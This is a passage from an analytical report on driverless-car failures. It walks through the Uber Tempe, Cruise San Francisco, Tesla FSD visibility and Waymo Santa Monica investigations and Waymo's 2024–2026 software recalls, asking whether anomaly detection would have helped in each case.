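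Koopman also told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, since Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble. The queue explains why the answers were late, but the cars' behavior was probably also a failure, because they waited for those answers in places where no car should wait. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stopped state without human help, and Smith argues that one that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably only Level 3. He wants SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

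Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively", and that it would revise its emergency procedures. It did not announce a better detector. These changes, which only another large outage will test properly, should make the cars request confirmation less often. That will help if most of the requests were unnecessary, but it could do harm if some were needed.

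Regulators have responded mainly to how companies operate their fleets. California's two regulators of driverless cars said they were looking into the incident, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, and both Koopman and Cummings called for further permits once a fleet passes a certain size. Texas has since adopted rules requiring emergency response plans, after robotaxis there blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Zoox, a Waymo competitor, told the Senate that it already monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if the staff are stretched.

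### Working detection or borrowed judgement

The companies present a request for help as a good sign, because the car has detected that it reached the limit of its abilities and responded sensibly. Tesla makes this argument in a filing to a California regulator, where it calls remote support an industry-wide safeguard and not a crutch, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. But Cummings says in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* that if people knew how often remote assistants were involved, "it would be clear how far away truly autonomous vehicles are".

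Both can be right, because they concern different stages. A car that requests a path round an odd road closure, like the cars in SAE's examples of remote assistance, has noticed the problem but can't solve it. Each such request is slight evidence against the idea that detection is what holds driverless cars back, and slight evidence that people still supply some of the judgement. How much they supply depends on whether they change the car's plan or only approve it.

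The trouble is that a car requests help only when it registers that it is unsure. A car that takes flood water for wet tarmac sends no request. Suppose two fleets each meet 1,000 difficult situations:

| Outcome (invented) | Cautious fleet | Overconfident fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Requests help | 200 | 40 |
| Proceeds alone, correctly | 795 | 920 |
| Proceeds alone, wrongly | 5 | 40 |

The overconfident fleet requests help a fifth as often as the other fleet but makes eight times as many mistakes, so a low request rate alone doesn't show that a fleet drives well. The falling request rate that Waymo reports could therefore reflect better driving or misplaced confidence. Waymo's low injury rate makes better driving the more likely explanation, at least for common hazards.

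In his letter, Markey also asked what proportion of remote sessions end with a person changing the car's driving plan, but none of the seven companies gave the figure. The cars depend far more on human judgement if agents change the plan half the time than if they approve it 98 times in 100, which would make their review mostly a formality.

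## Crash and defect investigations

Crash rates and help requests measure how often a fleet gets into trouble, but not what the software registered in the seconds before. For a few incidents, outsiders have examined the car's logs or other official evidence. Their accounts are detailed enough to trace how the car detected, interpreted and responded to the situation, and whether it switched to a fallback. Readers can also use them to apply, at least roughly, the test for incidents, which is whether a warning that the situation was unfamiliar would have changed the outcome.

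### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system that Uber was developing, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from Uber's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

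| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's label for the woman | Predicted path, and what the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane |
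| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency, but braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of objects with that label, which for a vehicle was to continue along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as standing still until the new label had lasted long enough for it to record new ones. It then predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the Volvo, as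 a car or a cyclist would. A straight line through all her recorded positions would presumably have led into the Volvo's lane, but the software never had them all at once. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it continually labelled as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

The car's sensors detected the woman early enough for it to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so this one had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. Radar had detected her 3.5 seconds before that.

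The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's design then held the brakes off for one more second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no sound alerted her. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. The delay is an example of requiring an alarm to persist before the car acts on it, and the car travelled about 19 metres while it lasted. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

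The Volvo could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Tempe police calculated that the SUV could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. It had about 22 metres left when the software began to suppress braking. If it had braked fully then, it would probably still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to build up pressure, but at a much lower speed.

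The detector played a small part in the crash. Unlike networks limited to the Cityscapes classes, Uber's system could label an object as unknown, or "other", and it did so 5.2 seconds before impact. But the software treated "other" objects as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A novelty alarm would have repeated information that the planning software was already ignoring, whether or not Uber's training data contained many people pushing bicycles.

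An audible alarm for the operator might have done more. She looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time from six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. But adding a chime for unknown objects would mean changing the car's design, and on a city street it might have sounded so often that she learned to ignore it.

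Volvo's emergency braking was switched off, partly because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with that system active and ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, without using a novelty detector. Uber has since changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes and to brake hard even when braking cannot prevent a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so its claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

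### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph. It then drove toward the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and it published both reports. Koopman (2024) based his analysis of the crash on these reports, which he counts as 109 pages from Quinn Emanuel and 86 redacted pages from Exponent.

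Up to the first impact, the car's perception worked. Exponent determined that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The trouble came afterwards, through three errors that Carrier Management (2024) lists:

- The car failed to detect where the woman was.
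- It misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and so classified the collision as a side impact.
- It had its own position wrong.

Because of the second error, the car pulled over, which was the software's response to a side impact, instead of making an emergency stop. The third error was that the car did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it kept looking for the side of the road, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Throughout this time, the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the car's maintenance.

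After a minor collision, a driver should usually pull over, because a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash. The Cruise car pulled over more or less as its designers intended, and in doing so injured someone further. It would have been safer to stay where it was. In the power cut two years later, Waymo's cars caused trouble in the same city by staying where they were. No single fallback suits both situations, so the car must interpret the scene correctly to choose between them, and a car in difficulty may be unable to do that.

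This complicates a common argument for detectors, that a car need not interpret a strange event correctly as long as it detects that something is unusual and falls back. A person beneath the car is extremely unusual, and a detector monitoring the left camera might well have flagged it. If the alarm had triggered the usual post-collision fallback, the car would still have pulled over, dragging the woman. If it had triggered the emergency stop, which was already among the car's responses, she would not have been dragged. Whether a detector would have helped therefore depends on which fallback Cruise's engineers would have connected to the alarm.

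### Tesla's supervised system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that uses only cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. This is a detector in the sense used in this report, although it looks for a poor camera view instead of strange objects on the road.

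NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or similar conditions. By March 18, 2026, when it moved the case to the next stage, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed so far, the software either did not detect the conditions that impaired the view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

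The system thus missed both the vehicle and the fact that its own view was too poor to rely on. The second failure matters more for a system that has a human supervisor, because a driver can see fog but cannot see that the software has lost the car in front. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2, similarly says that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to step in.

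Drivers can also miss a warning when the system has correctly detected a problem. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants the reasons and any tests of how drivers responded. It also wants to know what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce braking for false alarms related to poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. Moving a detection threshold to reduce false alarms usually has that effect. If it did here, some of the late warnings may come from a decision to bother drivers less, rather than from a limit on what a detector can do with camera images.

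Tesla started work on an improved detector on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. So an earlier warning would probably have helped in some of these crashes, if the driver was alert enough to use it. This case supports treating detection as a limit more clearly than the other three, because the alarm itself failed.

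The Tesla investigation is weaker evidence about rare events. NHTSA describes the visibility conditions as common, and low sun occurs every clear morning. These conditions change the whole image rather than adding something unusual, such as a canoe or a parade, and engineers can collect as many examples as they like. The investigation also concerns a supervised system. A driverless car with the same weakness would have no driver to warn, but other sensors might help it. Radar works through fog, and in its letter NHTSA asks Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us".

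In the letter, NHTSA also quotes Tesla's advertising, including a post claiming that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". It asks whether that claim matches how the system has performed in tests or on the road.

Tesla's reply was due on August 12. The investigation is now an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from about 2.4 million. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis has historically been the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months, which would mean September 2027. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in October 2026.

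### Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who came out from behind a parked vehicle near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

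According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), Waymo says its car "immediately detected" the child and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph at impact. Waymo also says that in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If that account is right, a novelty detector would not have helped. Children near a school in the morning are among the most familiar hazards in driving, and no score computed from camera images could have flagged this child while the child was hidden. Weather was not a factor either, since the day was clear and the road dry.

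What the car could see was the setting, and NHTSA is examining whether the car used enough caution for it, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Waymo's own numbers show how much a little caution might have been worth. A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ over a distance $d$ loses a fixed amount from the square of its speed:

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_{\text{start}}^2 - 2ad$$

Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 289 − 36 = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that approached about 1 mph slower, at just under 16 mph, and braked just as hard over the same distance would probably have stopped before it reached the child. This estimate is approximate because the speeds are rounded and a slower car would have arrived a moment later, when the child was somewhere else.

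The same formula weakens Waymo's comparison with a human driver, because the model driver seems to approach at the same 17 mph. A driver who saw the crossing guard and slowed to 12 mph would have hit the child at about 7 mph or less, even with the model's slower reactions. For judging Waymo's driving here, it would be more useful to find out whether attentive people do slow down that much beside double-parked cars than to measure how fast the software recognised the child.

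Neither federal investigation had reached a conclusion by the latest accounts. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause in September 2026, so Waymo is still the only source for the claim that detection was immediate.

### Which stage failed

| Case | Noticing | Interpreting | Responding | Falling back | Would a warning of unfamiliarity have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Worked, 5.6 seconds ahead | Failed; labels kept changing and the predicted paths were wrong | Failed; one-second delay, then no hard braking | Failed; operator was looking down | Probably not; the car had already labelled her "other" |
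| Cruise, San Francisco | Worked before the impact, failed after it | Failed; collision classified as a side impact | Chose to pull over because of that error | Carried out as designed, and dragged the woman | Only if the alarm had made the car stay put |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Failed; missed vehicles ahead and its own poor view | Too late to matter | Too late to matter | Driver got a late alert or none | Probably, in some of the crashes |
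| Waymo, Santa Monica | Worked once the child was visible, by Waymo's account | Worked, by the same account | Braked hard, but too late; approach speed under investigation | Not at issue | No |

This table can't show what percentage of unfamiliar events cars mishandle, because investigators open a file when something goes wrong, and the events that a car handled well leave no file. Average crash rates can be calculated per mile driven, but the table has no comparable total of unfamiliar events. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash and must have met other people crossing away from a crosswalk, but the NTSB's report has no count of those encounters or of how they ended. A fleet that mishandles four unfamiliar events out of 40 and one that mishandles four out of 40,000 could produce the same four investigations.

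The selection also favours failures that hurt people. Federal investigators look into a death or an injury to a child, but not a car that bends a wheel by driving over a plank. NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from finding them consistently.

Outsiders also depend on the companies for most of the evidence. Uber supplied the sensor data for the Tempe investigation. Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, stating in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. If Cruise's first version had been accepted,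 the case would have been recorded as a pedestrian thrown in front of a car that could not stop in time, and outsiders would not have known about the fallback failure.

Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares that closed a freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he was asleep with FSD engaged, but according to Digital Trends, investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on. The crash looks like a case of a car registering each cone but not the closed lane, though if FSD was off, it is evidence about sleepy drivers rather than anomaly detection.

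One well-documented crash can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it happens. The Tempe logs prove that a car can detect a person more than five seconds ahead, label her as unknown and still not brake. Tesla's response to NHTSA's July letter might provide some figures on frequency. Besides crash records, NHTSA requested the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, along with the miles that customers drive on FSD each month. Those figures would include the times when the detector worked, but Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential.

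## Waymo's software recalls, 2024 to 2026

Waymo filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. Recall filings are much shorter than crash investigations, but they cover more kinds of failure, and the manufacturer must state in each one what its software did wrong. Waymo's filings show fairly well which problems it could fix with software and which it dealt with by keeping its cars away from them.

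### What a software recall involves

American law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of any safety-related defect it finds, even one it has already fixed, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo owns its cars and updates them over the air, so the recalled cars don't have to go to a garage. In five of the eight recalls, Waymo had finished the update before it filed with NHTSA.

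| Filed | Vehicles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup |
| June 2024 | 672 | One car hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | One car drove into floodwater |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway roadworks 13 times |
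| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | One car crashed after losing sight of a police officer who had stopped it |

The number of vehicles recalled indicates almost nothing about how serious a fault was. Cars with the same software have the same fault, so one car hitting a pole led to a recall of 672 cars. Recalls have covered more vehicles over time mostly because the fleet has grown.

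Waymo writes the filings itself, on a federal form of three or four pages. The form has a box for the cause of the defect, but it is blank or marked "NR" (not reported) in the filings on the pickup, the pole, the school buses, the flood and the June roadworks. Any explanation in these filings is in the description of the defect and the chronology, and is sometimes only one clause long. The filings also contain no sensor logs, so readers have to rely on Waymo's wording to decide which stage failed.

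### A towed pickup, a pole and a chain

The oldest of these recalls concerns the sort of event people usually mean by the long tail. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving in the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the adjacent travel lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), adding that both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

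According to the filing, the software may have wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Waymo (2024) attributed this to the persistent mismatch between the directions in which the truck and the pickup pointed. It has not explained the prediction itself, but an invented example shows how such a mismatch could mislead a car. Suppose the software assumes that vehicles travel along the line of their bodies. A pickup that sits at 20 degrees to the road and moves at 10 metres per second should then shift sideways in two seconds by

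$$10 \times 2 \times \sin 20^\circ \approx 6.8\ \text{metres,}$$

which is more than the width of a lane. A car that plans on this basis expects the lane to be empty, but the pickup is still in it.

A detector based on prediction error might have caught this, because the forecast would have been wrong repeatedly while the pickup was in view. The relative speeds were so low that slowing slightly would probably have been enough. This recall supports the case for novelty detection better than the others do, although the damage was minor. The second collision also shows, on a small scale, how a whole fleet can share a failure. Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", but two of its cars encountered the same tow truck.

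The utility pole was a more ordinary object. On May 21, 2024, a car that was pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden pole at low speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
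- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The car had evidently detected the pole, since it gave it a damage score. Waymo doesn't define this score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs something like this to drive over an empty bag. A car that brakes for any solid object doesn't need to recognise novelty, but, as the pole shows, this protection fails if another component can class the object as harmless. Waymo changed both the software and the map, so that a hard road edge now separates such poles from the drivable surface.

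The recall over gates and chains followed an NHTSA investigation that cited 16 reports of collisions with such objects, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. Accounts differ on how hard the objects were to see. NHTSA said several of the incidents it was investigating were collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). NBC Washington says the software sometimes failed to detect low-visibility barriers.

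If the software did miss these objects, it was not necessarily because they were unfamiliar. A taut chain could hang between two lidar beams, and a novelty score calculated from lidar data could not flag a chain missing from that data. Waymo's update reached the whole fleet by December 26, 2024, and "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, according to the filing.

### School buses, and a remedy under review

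Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. The software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what others intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could infer that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way while the lights were still flashing. The car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but a rule about not blocking buses then overrode the rule about stopping for them. School buses are familiar objects, and a warning of unfamiliarity would not have settled which rule should take priority.

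The fault also came from an update to cars that had not behaved this way before. The release was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began installing the fix on November 5. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) attributes to NHTSA a figure of two million miles a week, which implies that the fleet drove roughly 15 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions, so crash rates would not have revealed it. Yet Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes, one while a student was still in the road.

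Waymo had earlier explained a similar event in Atlanta differently. It said the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. That would be a failure to notice the signals. Both explanations may be true of different incidents, and a federal finding attributes another illegal pass to wrong information from a remote agent. If several faults cause illegal passes, correcting one will not prevent them all.

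Waymo had updated every car by November 17, 2025, but Austin officials reported that its cars illegally passed school buses at least five times after the update, which was meant to prevent this, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy works, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency opened it because most of the known incidents took place after Waymo had declared the remedy complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026".

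That reply does not show that the cars have stopped passing buses, because a citation requires somebody to record the pass and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. The reply also suggests that citations continued for several months after the remedy. Still, if the cars were passing buses as often as in the previous autumn, some citations would probably have followed when the schools reopened.

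### Floodwater that the car had detected

The flood recall is the clearest case of a car that detected a hazard and mishandled it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The filing describes this as a general fault in the software, which may slow the car but not stop it when it detects such water on faster roads. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* places the event in San Antonio.

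An added alarm that the scene was unusual would have told the car less than it had already registered. The harder problem was deciding what to do about water of unknown depth. Suppose a needless stop costs $S$, driving into impassable water costs $L$, and $p$ is the probability that the water is impassable. Stopping is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{S}{S+L}$$

If driving into untraversable water is 50 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should stop whenever the probability $p$ that the water is untraversable is above about 2%. On a faster road a needless stop is more dangerous, because the driver behind may not brake in time. If it is five times as bad there, the threshold rises to about 9%. This may be why the fault appeared only on faster roads, although Waymo doesn't explain it. A car that has judged water "potentially untraversable" should be above either threshold, unless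 "potentially" covers very small probabilities. Slowing down is useful if the car can learn more in the extra seconds, but deep water is still dangerous at low speed.

Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive, rather than teaching them to stop. On the day of the event, it used weather rules and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It described this as an interim remedy while it developed a final one, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo later suspended service in Atlanta over floods, which was a broader restriction of the same kind.

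### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in late 2025 and has had to suspend it twice since. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps without recognising them and drove into planned roadworks, once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, one passenger said his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights.

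Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so it is impossible to tell how many of the seven Bay Area cars had each problem. Better recognition would help a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one. It might not help a car that steers between two cones to avoid a merging lorry, because that car may have recognised the closure and treated it as the lesser danger. In the filing, Waymo mentions only failures to recognise the signs for the six Phoenix events.

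The June remedy addressed both explanations. Waymo improved how well its cars recognize construction zones, raised the priority of these zones over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one, which is a practical version of the graded response to weak alarms. The company also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every affected car by June 29. Public rides seem to have resumed later, since Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the restart in Phoenix to July 29.

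The remedy did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Citing the new filing, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight more between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9. On November 5, three cars drove into active roadworks on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly used the shoulder to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

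California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department reached this conclusion despite the corrective actions and restrictions already in place, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The ban covers both testing and passenger service. It will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

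On November 19, Waymo filed a recall for all 4,488 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. At the end of November, the company had no final remedy and its freeway service was still suspended nationwide. Its cars can still drive on city streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo may test on freeways outside California with safety drivers aboard.

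The counts of 13 incidents in spring and 11 in autumn don't establish that the June remedy achieved very little. The 13 fell on three dates, and the cars shared the same software, so the spring figure may contain only three or four independent failures. The number of freeway miles is also missing. If the fleet drove three times as far on freeways in the autumn, its rate of incidents fell by more than two thirds. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it doesn't help here. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, and the June filing mentions none from the spring ones. But people work on foot in these lanes, and two dozen incursions without a reported collision or injury are weak evidence that those people are safe.

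### Whether roadworks are unfamiliar

Cones, barriers and lorries with flashing arrows are common on American freeways, and any developer can collect plenty of pictures of them, but road crews arrange them in different ways. Suppose a layout has ten features, such as where the cones begin, how many lanes are closed and where the nearest lorry is, and each feature can take four forms. That gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible layouts. A fleet that met a thousand new ones every week would need about twenty years to see them all.

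Nearly every closure, then, has a new exact layout, but hardly any contains new objects, and almost all require the car to do the same thing, which is to stay out of the lane behind the cones. The same choice of categories changed the Good-Turing estimate for the invented log of surprises. In the terms of Hodge and colleagues, a strange layout might be missing from the training data, or the model might have seen many similar layouts and learned them badly, and the filings don't show which.

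A novelty score for single objects probably would not have kept the May 18 cars from driving between the cones, and neither would an occupancy map. A detector that judged whole scenes might flag an odd closure, but if it responded to layouts it would also flag many of the numerous freeway closures that the car can handle. The cars seem to need a more reliable way to recognise closures, which are a well-known category, and a planner that gives them enough weight, rather than a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

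The Phoenix roadworks were planned, so a car with an accurate list of closures could have avoided the ramps without detecting the closures on the road. The list's accuracy would depend on road agencies publishing closures promptly and on crews keeping to the plan.

Officers stopped traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris, so nobody could have listed the stop in advance. Such stops are also much rarer than rows of cones. The incident is therefore more likely than any of the roadworks to count as an unfamiliar situation, even though patrol cars themselves are familiar objects. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block the Waymo car with their cruisers before it stayed back with the other traffic. An alarm that made the car slow down and stay behind the vehicles ahead would probably have helped, but one that made it stop in its lane might have caused a different problem.

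### An officer out of sight

Waymo's other November recall concerns a crash on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal report of what is probably the same crash. The report lists the location as Austin, the Waymo car's speed as 8 mph, and no injuries.

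The car detected the officer, interpreted the signal and obeyed it, but apparently stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of view. Uber's software in Tempe also stopped using information it needed, discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

A detector that scores each camera frame separately would have been particularly unhelpful here, because an officer standing in an intersection is somewhat unusual and an empty intersection is not. The score would have fallen just as the danger increased. The car also needed to use information from earlier frames. Waymo finished installing an update on November 6, but the published accounts don't explain how it works.

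### What the remedies gave up

Some remedies took much longer than others. The table shows the time from the first known event to the date when every affected car had the change.

| Recall | Remedy | Days to reach every car |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | Software | 32 |
| Utility pole | Software and map | 16 |
| Gates and chains | Software | About 2 years |
| School buses | Software; NHTSA is reviewing whether it works | 56 |
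| Flooded roads | Cars avoid risky times and places; final remedy in development when Waymo filed | 0 |
| Freeway roadworks, June | Freeway restrictions, then software, closure information and more remote help | 79 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | No freeway driving; final remedy in development | No final remedy yet |
| Manual traffic control | Software | 182 |

A company can keep its cars off a road within hours, because it doesn't first have to work out why they failed there. A software fix takes weeks or months, and in two cases the same behaviour came back afterwards. This strengthens Koopman's case against fixing surprises one kind at a time, because school buses and roadworks are far from the rarest situations a driverless car will meet.

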